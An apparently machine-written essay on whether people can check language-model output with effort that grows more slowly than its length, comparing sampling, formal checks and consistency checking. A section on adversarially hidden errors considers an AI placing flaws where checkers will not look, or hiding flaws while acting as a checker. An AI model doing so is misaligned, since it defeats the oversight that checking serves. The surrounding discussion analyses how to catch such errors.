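# Can people check the output of language models with effort that grows more slowly than its length?

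## What checking a model's output costs a person

Large language models generate text, computer code and mathematical proofs much faster than people can read them, and their mistakes are written as fluently as everything else. Anyone who wants to rely on the output for a medical record or a piece of control software still has to establish that it is right, which takes human time that a faster model does not reduce. This is already a problem in science. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter against bad ones, and that AI has removed much of that labour without a comparable reduction in the work of verifying the result. The hours people have for checking limit how much output they can safely use, and they could use a good deal more if checking time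 grew more slowly than the output.

### Length, effort and growth

A *claim* is one statement in an output that can be true or false on its own, such as "the trial enrolled 412 patients". *Output length* (*n*) is the number of claims in the output, though for code it is sometimes easier to count lines. *Checking effort* is the time a person spends determining whether the output is right, excluding machine time. Effort is *linear* if the time per claim stays fixed as the output grows, and that fixed time is the *coefficient*. Effort is *sub-linear* if the time per claim tends to zero as the output grows.

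A reader who needs two minutes to check each claim would spend 400 minutes on a report of 200 claims. The reader could use a tool that halves the time per claim, or a method that saves nothing at 200 claims but whose total effort grows with the square root of the report's length.

| Claims | Two minutes each | Tool that halves the time | Square-root method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min |
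| 2,000 | 66 h 40 min | 33 h 20 min | about 21 h |
| 20,000 | about 667 h | about 333 h | 66 h 40 min |

The tool is faster for the short report. The two methods take the same time at 800 claims, and beyond that the square-root method is faster by a growing margin. Its time per claim falls from two minutes to 38 seconds to 12 seconds as the report gets longer, while the tool's stays at one minute. Reducing the time per claim is useful, but with the tool, a report ten times as long still takes ten times as long to check.

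*HoT* (2025) tests a way of prompting a model to highlight the facts its answer draws on. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and the highlights cut the average time per answer from about 62 seconds to 47. They also made the students more inclined to accept the answer, which is harmful when the answer is wrong. At 47 seconds per answer, the total checking time would still grow in proportion to the number of answers.

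### The parts of checking

To check a claim, a person reads it, finds evidence that bears on it and compares the two. Somebody must also judge whether all the claims are consistent with one another. The effort these steps take grows at different rates as the output gets longer.

The effort of reading an output grows with its length, *n*. Ma points out that prose flattens an argument into a sequence, so the reader also has to work out which evidence belongs to which claim and which assumptions the author left unstated. Each additional person who checks the text has to repeat this work.

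Finding the evidence can be the most expensive part of checking. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, web search accounted for roughly two-thirds of the cost of running automated fact-checkers. But the searching need not grow in proportion to the number of claims. If twenty claims rest on one paper, the checker has to find that paper only once. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) includes a cheaper version of its automated checker that handles related claims together so that they share evidence. However, a report may not show which claims share a source. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, notes that the citation supporting a sentence may appear several sentences or even a section earlier, so the checker has to trace it back.

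The time a person needs to compare claims with evidence grows in proportion to *n*, and the time per sentence depends heavily on how the model wrote it. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed crowd workers as they decided whether the cited sources supported a sentence. Sentences that reworded a quotation took over 40% longer to check than the quotation itself. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote freely, with citations attached afterwards, took about three times as long. They had 3.1 citations each on average, compared with 1.2 for the quoted ones.

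Judging a report as a whole is the hard part, because even effort that grows in proportion to length would be a good result. A checker who compares every claim with every other faces 19,900 pairs in a report of 200 claims and almost two million in a report of 2,000, and can still miss a contradiction. For example, a report might state that a committee has five members, that three members voted yes on a motion and that three voted no. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three if each member votes once. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that much larger sets of claims can also be inconsistent only as a whole. Their worst case amounts to a ring of switches, where each claim states that two neighbouring switches are in the same position or in opposite ones. The claims are consistent exactly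 when the number of "opposites" is even, so changing any one claim changes the answer, and a checker who skips one claim learns nothing about whether the whole set is consistent.

*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, gives the condition under which comparing parts locally is enough to catch contradictions: the overlaps between the parts must form a tree, meaning that no chain of overlaps loops back to its start. If there are loops, checks on groups of any fixed size can miss a contradiction. A report whose sections each build on one earlier section is much easier to check than one in which every section refers to every other.

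### Where cost does not follow length

So far we have assumed a coefficient of two minutes. In practice it ranges from seconds to hours, and a one-word answer can take longer to check than a long list. Huang and colleagues had doctoral students verify claims from AI-written research reports in their own specialities. A single hard claim could take hours. Checking all 621 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or roughly 39 minutes per claim, including repeat visits.

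The important factor is how much easier an answer is to confirm than to find. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the classic example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Nobody can practically recover the primes from their product, but anyone with a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second. The answer "there is no solution" is about as short as an answer can be, but the post notes that it is usually much harder to certify, because the checker cannot easily tell whether the search went far enough.

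Other tasks offer no shortcut for checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as checkers, found that confirming a recalled fact took essentially the same knowledge as producing it, whereas Sudoku was easy to verify. The essay *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds two more tasks without a shortcut, translation and retrieving one number from one table in each of a million PDF files. To check any of those numbers, a person has to open the file and find the table.

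Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, observes that it is easy to check whether code passes a particular test but hard to check whether it does everything its specification demands. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) makes a similar point about security, where confirming that a program has no vulnerabilities may require a full audit even if the program was easy to write. The essay is therefore too generous in counting code as easy to check because one can run it.

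A shorter answer often takes no less time to check than a longer answer to the same question. Worledge and colleagues also timed people checking entire responses. The condensed responses had far fewer words than the ones stitched together from quotations, but people took as long or longer to verify them. Condensing slows checking because it combines several sources in one sentence, and the checker has to separate them again. The comparison is rough because it covers only responses in which every sentence had a citation.

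To find what a summary left out, someone has to go through the source, however short the summary is. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, work with hospital records, where the notes for one admission average about 580 sentences. They observe that a reader can check an invented statement because it appears in the summary, but has no fixed list of claims to check for omissions. In an evaluation they cite, clinicians who reviewed 147 AI-generated chart summaries flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements.

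Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured the difference in workload between checking a summary for unsupported claims and checking it for omissions. Their system marks sentences for a clinician to review, with thresholds set to keep the risk of missed errors below 15%. On one hospital's discharge summaries, it marked about 8 of 36 summary sentences as possibly unsupported. To catch omissions in the same summaries, it had to show the clinician 236 of roughly 359 source sentences. The work of checking for omissions depends on the length of the source and hardly at all on the length of the summary, *n*. It is therefore sub-linear in a narrow sense, but the clinician still has to review about two-thirds of the source.

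### Three guarantees

How much checking is enough depends on the *guarantee* the user wants, meaning what they would be justified in believing about the output afterwards. Three kinds of guarantee matter here, and they differ in whether checking effort can grow more slowly than the output's length.

The strictest standard is that the output contains no errors. This gets harder to meet as the output grows, even if the model gets no worse. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A report of 200 claims is then free of errors about 13% of the time, and a report of 2,000 claims practically never. To give the longer report a 90% chance of having no errors, the share of wrong claims must fall to about one in 19,000. Unless the checker knows something about where errors lie or how the output is built, they have to check every claim, and they may still miss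 errors. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers, most of them deliberately false, among the ones their specialists were judging, and the unaided specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

A weaker guarantee is that the *error rate*, the share of claims that are wrong, is no higher than some limit, such as 1%. The effort needed to check this hardly depends on the output's length. Computer scientists study the general idea as property testing. *Property Testing via Set-Theoretic Operations* (2010) describes an algorithm that reads a vanishingly small part of a huge input and decides, with high probability, whether the input has some property or is far from having it. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) explains that for some properties, the running time depends only on how far counts as "far", not on the size of the input. However, an input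 that is almost right may pass, and a report of 2,000 claims that meets a 1% limit can contain twenty false ones.

Bedi and colleagues use both kinds of guarantee in one system. For unsupported statements, they limit the probability that the system leaves *any* unmarked in a summary. For omissions, they limit the expected *fraction* missed, reasoning that one overlooked sentence in a long note should not make the whole document a failure. A patient might disagree if that sentence was important to their care.

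A guarantee of an acceptable expected loss weighs each possible error by its probability and by the damage it would do, so a wrong dose counts for more than a misspelt street name. Checking effort can still grow linearly with output under this guarantee. Suppose every unchecked claim carries an expected loss of one dollar, checking a claim removes that loss, and the user can tolerate a total expected loss of 100 dollars. The user must then check 100 claims out of 200, and 1,900 out of 2,000, because every claim beyond the first 100 requires another check. Effort grows more slowly than output if the damage is concentrated in a few claims, such as doses, whose number rises more slowly than the length of the text, and if somebody can tell which claims those are.

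### Whose effort, and how many outputs

Much of the literature on verification measures machine work. In *VEX-Bench*, the cheapest models generated an article for about a tenth of a cent, and checking it with the automated fact-checker cost over 20 cents. By the definition used here, that check took no human effort. So a method may use enormous amounts of computing and still count as sub-linear, provided the person's share stays small. That doesn't settle what the person is entitled to believe afterward. The detector that Lin and colleagues built ranks every sentence of a patient's record by machine, has a language model compare the top 100 with the summary for between 3 and 13 cents, and presents whatever the summary seems to lack. In their trial, two clinicians each reviewed ten such sentences per admission, instead of the several hundred a full search would have required, and had no way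 of knowing what lay below the cut-off.

Under linear checking, 2,000 claims take 66 hours and 40 minutes to check, whether they arrive as one report or ten. The square-root method reduces this to about 21 hours for a single report of 2,000 claims, but saves no time on ten separate reports of 200. An office that receives many short outputs can recover the saving by pooling them into one batch, but then the guarantee covers the batch, and a person who acts on a single report learns only how good the reports are on average. Ma has a similar worry about science, where the effort per paper may hold steady while the total grows with the number of papers.

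*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an early mistake in a long output makes later ones more likely, because the language model continues from its own text. A check partway through that catches the mistake stops it from spreading. But when each part depends on many others, correctness is a property of the whole text, so checking only the opening portion cannot establish it.

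### What the linear argument assumes

The argument that checking effort must grow with the length of the output depends on four premises: the checker must find every error, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, correctness can be judged only by reading, and a person must do the reading. It also depends on the modest assumption that every claim takes at least some minimum time to check. If all of this holds, the total effort is at least that minimum time multiplied by *n*, the number of claims.

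People who hold opposing views each reject one premise. Advocates of sampling don't think checkers must find every error, and settle for a limit on the error rate. Others hold that models, or programs that monitor them, can mark the doubtful claims so that people know where to look. Advocates of formal proofs and tests deny that anyone has to read the output to know that it is correct. Those who would have other AI systems do the checking accept that something must read every line, but don't think it has to be a person.

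## The view that checking must grow with the output

Suppose a report contains *n* claims and exactly one of them is wrong. The checker can't tell from the text which one it is, and checking one claim reveals nothing about the others. A checker who inspects *b* claims then finds the error with probability *b*/*n*, because each claim is equally likely to be the wrong one. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the checker must inspect 95% of the claims, which is 190 out of 200 or 1,900 out of 2,000. At two minutes per claim, that takes 6 hours 20 minutes for the shorter report and 63 hours 20 minutes for the longer one.

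Choosing the claims cleverly doesn't help. Each claim that turns out to be right tells the checker only that the error is somewhere else, so after *k* right claims the next one is wrong with probability 1/(*n* − *k*). The chance of getting through *b* claims without meeting the error is

(*n* − 1)/*n* × (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *b*)/(*n* − *b* + 1) = (*n* − *b*)/*n*,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. That leaves *b*/*n* as the chance of finding it, whatever order the checker chooses.

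If there are several errors, a checker will find one of them sooner but will have more trouble finding them all. If 20 of 2,000 claims are wrong, a checker who wants a 95% chance of catching every one can leave only five claims unread. Careless reading increases the amount of checking needed. If a reader notices a false claim 60% of the time, about as often as Huang and colleagues' specialists judged the hidden claims correctly, one complete reading has only a 60% chance of catching a given error, and four independent readers are needed to raise that chance above 95%.

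*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a similar bound for a conversation in which a model tries to convince an organiser that a schedule meets all its requirements. Before the conversation, the organiser writes out the complete list of requirements, for example that one speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organiser then draws requirements at random and checks them against the records. A false claim has a known chance of failing each check, however persuasive the model is, but a longer list requires more checks. If the schedule violates one requirement out of 200, the organiser needs 598 draws for a 95% chance of catching the violation when requirements can be drawn more than once, or 190 when they can't.

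The single-error bound depends on the four premises set out earlier and on a fifth, that the truth of one claim is independent of the truth of another. The fifth premise is often false for real reports. For example, a wrong total doesn't match the figures above it, so a checker who adds them up may catch the error without looking up the total's source.

The bound also applies only if there is an error to find, and a user may have reason to think there probably isn't one. Suppose one in ten of a model's reports contains a single error and the rest contain none. The user can then be 95% sure that a report is clean after inspecting about 53% of its claims and finding nothing wrong. If half the reports contain an error, the user has to inspect about 95% of the claims to be equally sure. So a good model saves work, but the user still checks a fixed share of the claims. The saving also shrinks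 as reports get longer, because longer reports are more likely to contain an error.

### Liang's model of human effort

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that all the human work of using an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, grows in proportion to the task. Liang treats a task as a series of *E* decisions and divides human effort into four terms: specifying the task, verifying the output, correcting errors, and breaking the task into pieces the agent can handle.

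Specification grows with *E* because the agent cannot guess what the person wants in some fixed share of the decisions, which Liang calls the novel ones. Liang argues that verification effort is at least a constant times *E* because any meaningful check inspects at least a fraction of the output. For correction, Liang models the agent as drifting at random from the intended path. The distance it strays typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, so keeping it within a fixed tolerance requires a person to step in at regular intervals. If the drift is 0.1 per step and the tolerance is 1, the interval is on the order of 100 steps. Liang offers no separate derivation for decomposition.

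The model makes five assumptions, and Liang discusses what would happen if each one failed.

| Assumption | If it fails, according to Liang |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent of one another | One instruction can settle many decisions, and effort might grow slightly more slowly than *E* |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | Partly predictable decisions soften the picture, but growth stays linear |
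| Verifying means inspecting the output | Tests and formal proofs could reduce verification to a constant |
| The person knows in advance what they want | Working it out along the way takes at least linear effort |
| The agent does not learn during the task | Specification might grow only with the logarithm of *E* |

Under these assumptions total effort is linear in *E*, because it is the sum of four terms proportional to *E*. Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", but also makes the more surprising claim that effort must be either linear or constant. Partial improvements in the agent lower the coefficient, and effort stops growing with the task only when all four coefficients reach zero.

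This follows only because the model keeps the coefficients fixed as *E* grows. If the share of the output that needs checking fell in proportion to 1/√*E*, the total would grow with √*E*, like the square-root method in the earlier table. Liang doesn't argue that the share cannot fall this way, and concedes that the missing middle is the prediction "most likely to be wrong". In one of the paper's illustrations, the total effort for routine decisions grows with the logarithm of *E*, which is the kind of growth the claim excludes.

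The simulations can't settle whether checking must grow with the output. Liang ran four versions of the model on tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 trials at each length, and fitted exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. An exponent of 1 means linear growth, and 0.5 would mean growth with the square root. But the program adds a fixed amount of verification effort for every decision, so it could hardly have produced anything but linear growth. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same results. In the version with the least novelty, 10% of decisions are novel, and each of those takes one unit of effort to specify. The agent gets 70% of the novel decisions and 5% of the routine ones wrong, which is 11.5% overall, and each error takes two units to correct. Adding 0.05 units for verification gives 0.1 + 0.23 + 0.05 = 0.38 units per decision at any length. The simulation gave 0.377 at 5,000 decisions.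 Liang says that the simulations do not prove the model.

Liang also lists field studies that fit this view, including a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals in which greater use of AI was associated with less stable software. These studies give reason to doubt that AI always saves time. But none of the results Liang cites compares human effort on short and long tasks, so they can't be used to estimate an exponent for how effort grows with length.

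Liang accepts that the verification bound may not hold for work that a machine can check, such as code with tests or mathematics with formal proofs. The bound is meant for strategy, design and writing, where a person has to exercise judgment. Liang thinks the thesis is most likely to fail because agents learn to learn during a task, but that would reduce only the specification term. In a simulation where the agent correctly infers 99% of what the person wants, effort falls to 0.06 units per decision, of which 0.05 is verification. With a very good agent, most of the linear growth therefore comes from the assumption that a person must inspect a fixed share of the output.

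### Reliability over many steps

Liang also argues from the reliability of each step. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. The same arithmetic makes a long report unlikely to be free of errors. The argument assumes that a single failure ruins the result and that the agent never notices and repairs its own mistakes.

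Liang's remedy is to have a person stop the agent at checkpoints and correct any errors. To keep the chance of success between checkpoints at 80% or more, the person must intervene every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and every 4 steps if each is 95% reliable. The number of checkpoints therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task.

The amount of checking depends on what the person does at each checkpoint. If they read everything the agent has done since the last checkpoint, they eventually read all of its work, and spacing checkpoints further apart only reduces interruptions. If they can judge the work from its current state, for instance by seeing whether a half-built program runs, each checkpoint takes about the same time, so fewer checkpoints mean less work. This kind of check can miss mistakes from earlier steps, because a program that contains them may still run.

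Raising an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the interval between checkpoints from 22 steps to 223. Liang cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same engineering effort, and concludes that lengthening the interval takes a lot of effort. But a tenfold reduction in checkpoints for the same effort each time suggests otherwise. A task of 1,000 steps at 99.9% needs about as many checkpoints as a task of 100 steps at 99%. The number of checkpoints still grows in proportion to the length of the task for any one agent, but it need not over successive generations of agents if reliability improves as fast as the tasks get longer.

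### What it takes to trust an agent

People check less when they trust the agent, and Liang grants that a perfectly trusted agent would need no verification. However, Liang adds that "calibrating that trust itself requires O(*E*) experience", meaning experience in proportion to the size of the task. The paper gives no derivation for this claim, although the whole case for linear verification depends on it when agents are good.

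Liang's claim about growth can be derived for the strictest guarantee, which is that the agent makes no errors. Suppose a user wants an agent with at least a 95% chance of making 2,000 decisions without an error. Its error rate must be no higher than about one in 39,000. The user can't know that rate directly and has to estimate it from the agent's record. If errors are independent, the user needs about 117,000 checked decisions in a row without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough. That is 58 times the length of the task. A task twice as long needs a record twice as long, as Liang claims, but checking the output directly would take far less work.

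But a user who has checked 117,000 decisions once can rely on the same record for every later task of the same length. After 59 such tasks, the effort per task is less than reading everything would have taken, and it continues to fall. Liang's *E* is the size of one task, whereas people learn whom to trust over many tasks. Liang discusses spreading effort over many tasks only as a way for more decisions to become routine.

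A user can also accept a weaker guarantee, that an agent's error rate is below some fixed limit. The length of the track record needed to establish this does not depend on the next task.

In practice, a long record is less useful than this suggests. It is evidence about one version of the agent doing one kind of work, and a developer who releases a new version every few months may make the old record obsolete before it has saved as much checking as it took to build. The calculation also holds only if future errors resemble those in the record. An agent that makes mistakes mainly on unusual tasks could build up an error-free record on ordinary ones.

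### Links between claims

The argument so far is about checking claims one at a time. If checkers must also compare claims with one another, their effort could grow faster than the output's length, rather than in proportion to it.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, describe an answer as a network, which they call a composition graph. Its nodes are the claims in the answer, the people and things those claims mention, and the intermediate conclusions. A link joins two nodes when one has to fit with the other, as when a cause must come before its effect. They state in a lemma that the work of checking the answer for consistency is at least proportional to the number of links, because the checker has to look at every link, just as the checker has to look at every claim in the single-error bound.

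Mason and Anand then say that in ordinary language the number of links grows faster than the number of claims, because each claim takes part in several constraints, but that doesn't follow. If every claim has four links, a report of 200 claims has 400 links and a report of 2,000 claims has 4,000. Having several links per claim raises the total, but growth is still linear. Links grow faster than claims only if each claim has more links in a longer text. For example, if 5% of all possible pairs constrain each other, 200 claims have 995 links and 2,000 claims have 99,950. Mason and Anand do not measure which pattern real answers follow. They confirmed their main theorems with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but this lemma is not among the results they list.

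The lemma also applies only if every link requires its own check. Often some links follow from others. In a timetable of 200 sessions that share a room, any two could clash, so there are 19,900 possible clashes. A checker who sorts the sessions by starting time can then compare each one with the next, which takes 199 comparisons. If every session ends before the next begins, no two overlap.

He and colleagues save effort in a similar way. For sets of 30 to 100 claims, comparing every pair takes between 435 and 4,950 calls to a language model. The number of queries in their method grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, provided that each contradiction involves only a few claims. But a query can include many claims, so the amount of text to read falls by less than the number of queries. No shortcut of this kind can handle their ring of switches, because that contradiction involves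 every claim in the ring.

Mason and Anand assume the checker sees only the finished text and must work out the links between claims from it. If the model listed the links with its answer, the checker could skip that search but would still have to compare the linked claims and make sure the list was complete.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, suggest a formula in which the effort of checking grows at least as fast as length. They study systems that generate candidate discoveries, verify them and train on the ones they accept. In an appendix, they set the effort of verifying a candidate equal to a constant times its length raised to a power β, where β is at least 1. If β is 1.5, a report ten times as long takes about 32 times as much effort to check, and if β is 2 it takes 100 times as much. The 400 minutes for a report of 200 claims would become about 211 hours or 667 hours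 for 2,000 claims. But they present the formula as an example of a stylised model and do not derive it or estimate β from data. Requiring β to be at least 1 also rules out sub-linear growth from the start. The effort in the formula may equally be machine time rather than human time. Their main theorem, that finding more discoveries takes disproportionately more work, concerns the work of generating candidates.

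They do derive a result that gives a better reason to expect the effort of checking to rise. As a system uses up the easy discoveries, its checker has to become more accurate. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, 10% are right and new, and the rest are already known. The checker accepts every right candidate, and the user wants at most 5% of newly accepted items to be wrong. The checker can then let through at most about 1% of the wrong candidates. If only 1% of candidates are right and new, and half are still wrong, that limit falls to about 0.1%. If more accurate checks take more time, each candidate takes more time to check even though its length hasn't increased. This would affect a laboratory looking for rare new results much more than an office that produces routine reports.

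### Errors that someone has hidden

Many people expect checking to be easier than producing, which would at least keep the effort per page low. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this in the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traces the intuition to NP problems, roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. He argues that because these problems are selected for being easy to check, they don't show that checking is easier in general.

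His counterexample concerns whether a computer program eventually halts or runs forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. One could run the program and wait, but no computable formula can give a limit on the wait from the program's length, so a short program can take longer to check than any such formula allows. Waiting uses machine time rather than human effort, but anyone who wants an answer sooner has to understand the program.

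Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato examine the same intuition for statements about what a program does, such as "this number is never negative". They compare finding true statements with checking proposed ones. When there are finitely many possible statements, a method for solving either problem yields a method for solving the other. Finding can be harder than checking only when there are infinitely many. Their result covers whether a program can do the job at all, but not how long it would take.

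The discussion below Wentworth's post is mostly about whether his example matters in practice. One commenter points out that the person who receives the work can refuse it. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall might deliver one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, which would take very precise instruments to confirm. The customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program they find hard to judge.

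This works as long as the customer can tell which cases are doubtful. But according to a defence of the post, the danger comes from an adversary who looks for outputs that seem fine to the checker and are not, so the customer would never ask for another try. On the same view, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence.

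A commenter on the other side replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and argued that people can delegate work to an AI if they have a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That standard is sensible for a user who can punish or replace whoever is caught, but less useful to someone who is about to act on a single report and would be harmed by a single missed error.

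The single-error bound is more realistic when an adversary is trying to hide an error. In an ordinary report, errors may cluster in the difficult passages, and the checker can start there. An adversary will put the error where the checker is least likely to look, so a checker who always reads the same 95% of the claims will miss it every time. Choosing the claims at random restores the 95% chance of finding it, provided the adversary can't predict the choice, but the checker still has to read just as many claims.

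The best reply is that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find, even though an attacker can concentrate on one place while a defender must cover everything. Security holes in code are hard to spot, but once somebody points to one, others can usually see that it is real. People could therefore have an AI look for flaws and judge only the ones it reports. One objection is that the user can't tell when to stop. After fixing a reported problem, the user still doesn't know that nothing else is wrong, and an AI's assurance of this is hard to verify. It's true that this process can't guarantee there are no errors. Still, if the AI that looks for flaws is good enough and isn't hiding any itself, the fact that every claim needs inspecting doesn't mean that a person must inspect every one.

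The two sides also disagree about whether there are flaws that people fail to recognise even when someone explains them. Those who worry about such flaws argue that people would usually miss them, so the lack of known examples proves little. The other side suggests searching for flaws that take an expert one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack. The commenter who proposed this looked at some entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone pointed it out. This is encouraging, but people wrote those entries for other people, and the argument is about what an AI somewhat more capable than its checkers could produce.

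Other commenters think the halting example is incomplete, because whoever supplies a program that halts could also supply a proof that it does, and the customer could reject any proof that was too hard to follow. A program with no loops and no calls to itself needs almost no proof, because anyone can see that it must end. Some websites similarly accept formatted text from visitors but not raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to show that a piece of HTML is harmless. Another commenter's example of something hard to check is the product of two large primes, which is very difficult to recognise as such unless its maker also supplies the primes.

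## The view that a sample is enough

People who favour sampling accept that finding every error means reading nearly everything. They only want to know that errors are rare, which engineers can establish for factory goods without examining most of them. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, showed how a buyer could decide whether to accept a batch after inspecting part of it. In this method, called *acceptance sampling*, the inspector draws pieces at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the batch if the count is no higher than a number fixed in advance.

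*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) lists the sample sizes that the Bell telephone system used. Suppose an inspector wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 1% of the pieces are defective. If defects are normally very rare, the tables give a sample of 140 pieces for a batch of 200, 205 for 1,000 and 230 for 10,000. The largest batch is fifty times the size of the smallest, but its sample is less than twice as large.

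The sample size levels off because a random draw has a 1% chance of finding a defect whether there are 10 defects among 1,000 pieces or 100 among 10,000. Likewise, if 1% of the claims in a long output are wrong, the chance that *m* random checks all miss them is 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 5% at *m* = 299. A checker who finds no errors in 299 randomly chosen claims can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all claims are wrong. At two minutes per claim, this takes about ten hours. Checking every claim would take 100 hours for an output of 3,000 claims and 100,000 hours for one of 3 million.

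Strictly, 284 checks are enough for 3,000 claims, because the sample uses up almost a tenth of the output. Sampling saves much less work on short outputs. In a report of 200 claims, a 1% limit means two errors, and the checker has to read 155 claims to be equally confident.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, the *rule of three*. If *m* checks turn up no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*m*, so 300 clean checks give a limit of 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%. This is because the chance of seeing no errors at an error rate *r* is roughly e^(−*rm*), which equals 5% when *rm* is close to 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered.

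### When the sample contains errors

The 299 checks are enough only if they find no errors. A model that gets 0.5% of its claims wrong is well within the 1% limit, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. The checker can allow for one error by planning 473 checks from the start. To pass the 0.5% model 95% of the time and still fail a 1% model 95% of the time, the checker needs about 3,140 checks on a very long output and has to allow up to 22 errors. These numbers don't depend on the output's length, but the checker must read much more when the model is only somewhat better than the limit.

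Somebody also has to deal with the outputs that fail. When a batch fails, Dodge and Romig's inspector checks every piece and replaces the defective ones. Their example is a batch of 1,000 pieces with a 3% limit, from a factory where 0.45% of pieces are usually defective. If the inspector samples 75 pieces and allows no defects, he rejects 29% of batches and inspects 340 pieces per batch on average. If he samples 170 and allows two defects, he rejects only 4% of batches and inspects 205 pieces on average.

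If a person reads every output that fails the sample test in full, the average effort can still grow almost linearly with length. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of claims wrong and the checker uses the 299-claim test. About 26% of outputs fail, so the average effort is about 1,000 checks for an output of 3,000 claims and 8,000 for one of 30,000. A larger sample that allows a few errors avoids this problem. When the model's error rate is well below the limit, the chance of a false alarm falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the output's length.

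A user could avoid the reading by discarding a failed output and having the model write another. But an output with exactly 1% of its claims wrong has about a 5% chance of passing, so if the model writes 14 such outputs, at least one is more likely than not to pass.

### What a pass is worth

The 95% figure describes how often a bad output would fail the check. It does not give the chance that an output which passed is good, because that also depends on how many bad outputs there were to begin with. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this chance the *predictive value of a pass*. In their model, an output of *n* claims is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with *f* false claims. Before the check, the chance that it is reliable is *p*. The checker draws *b* claims at random and passes the output if all of them are right. Reliable outputs always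 pass, and unreliable ones pass with probability *q*, so by Bayes' rule

predictive value of a pass = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If half the outputs are reliable and an unreliable one passes 22% of the time, an output that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable.

The next step is to find the number of checks that keeps *q* at a level the user can tolerate. Each check has roughly an *f*/*n* chance of hitting a false claim, so the chance that all *b* checks miss is about (1 − *f*/*n*)ᵇ, or e^(−*bf*/*n*). Solving for *b* gives

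*b* ≈ (*n*/*f*) ln(1/*q*).

If the number of false claims stays the same, the number of checks grows in proportion to *n*. The formula gives too many checks when the sample is a large part of the output. For two false claims among 80 and a tolerated *q* of 25%, it gives 55 checks, but the exact number is 40. For two false claims among 10 and the same *q*, the exact number is 5, so the checker has to check half the claims in both cases.

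Bańka and Chudziak tried this on sets of claims from FEVEROUS, a collection in which people have labelled each claim by whether text and tables support it. When a set had two false claims and the checker examined five claims, it missed both errors 22% of the time in sets of 10 claims and 88% of the time in sets of 80. The chance that a set that passed had no false claims fell from 82% to 53%, barely above the 50% chance before any checking. The share of all sets that passed rose from 61% to 94%, so an office that tracked only its pass rate would think quality had improved.

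They also work out when a pass justifies using an output. If acting on an unreliable output does nine times as much harm as acting on a reliable one does good, an output that passes must have at least a 90% chance of being reliable. When an unreliable output contains two false claims, reaching that level requires checking 7 claims out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

The experiment used constructed sets of claims, and its checker was perfect because the program looked up the labels. Random draws from such sets were almost bound to give the formula's answer, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about how language models make mistakes. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that in real outputs errors may be correlated and some claims matter more than others.

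### A fixed rate or a fixed number

The two results, that 299 checks are enough at any length and that checks must grow with length, are compatible because they treat *f* differently. If *f* stays at two as the output grows from 10 claims to 80, the model's error rate falls to an eighth of what it was, and rarer errors are harder to find. If the error rate instead stays at *r*, then *f* = *rn* and the formula becomes *b* ≈ (1/*r*) ln(1/*q*), which doesn't depend on *n*. With an error rate of 1% and a tolerated miss probability of 5%, it gives about 300 checks. When Bańka and Chudziak let a fifth of the claims be false at every length, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76%.

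The number of clean checks needed for 95% confidence therefore depends on what the user wants to rule out.

| Claims in the output | To show that fewer than 1% are wrong | To show that fewer than 30 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 284 | 284 |
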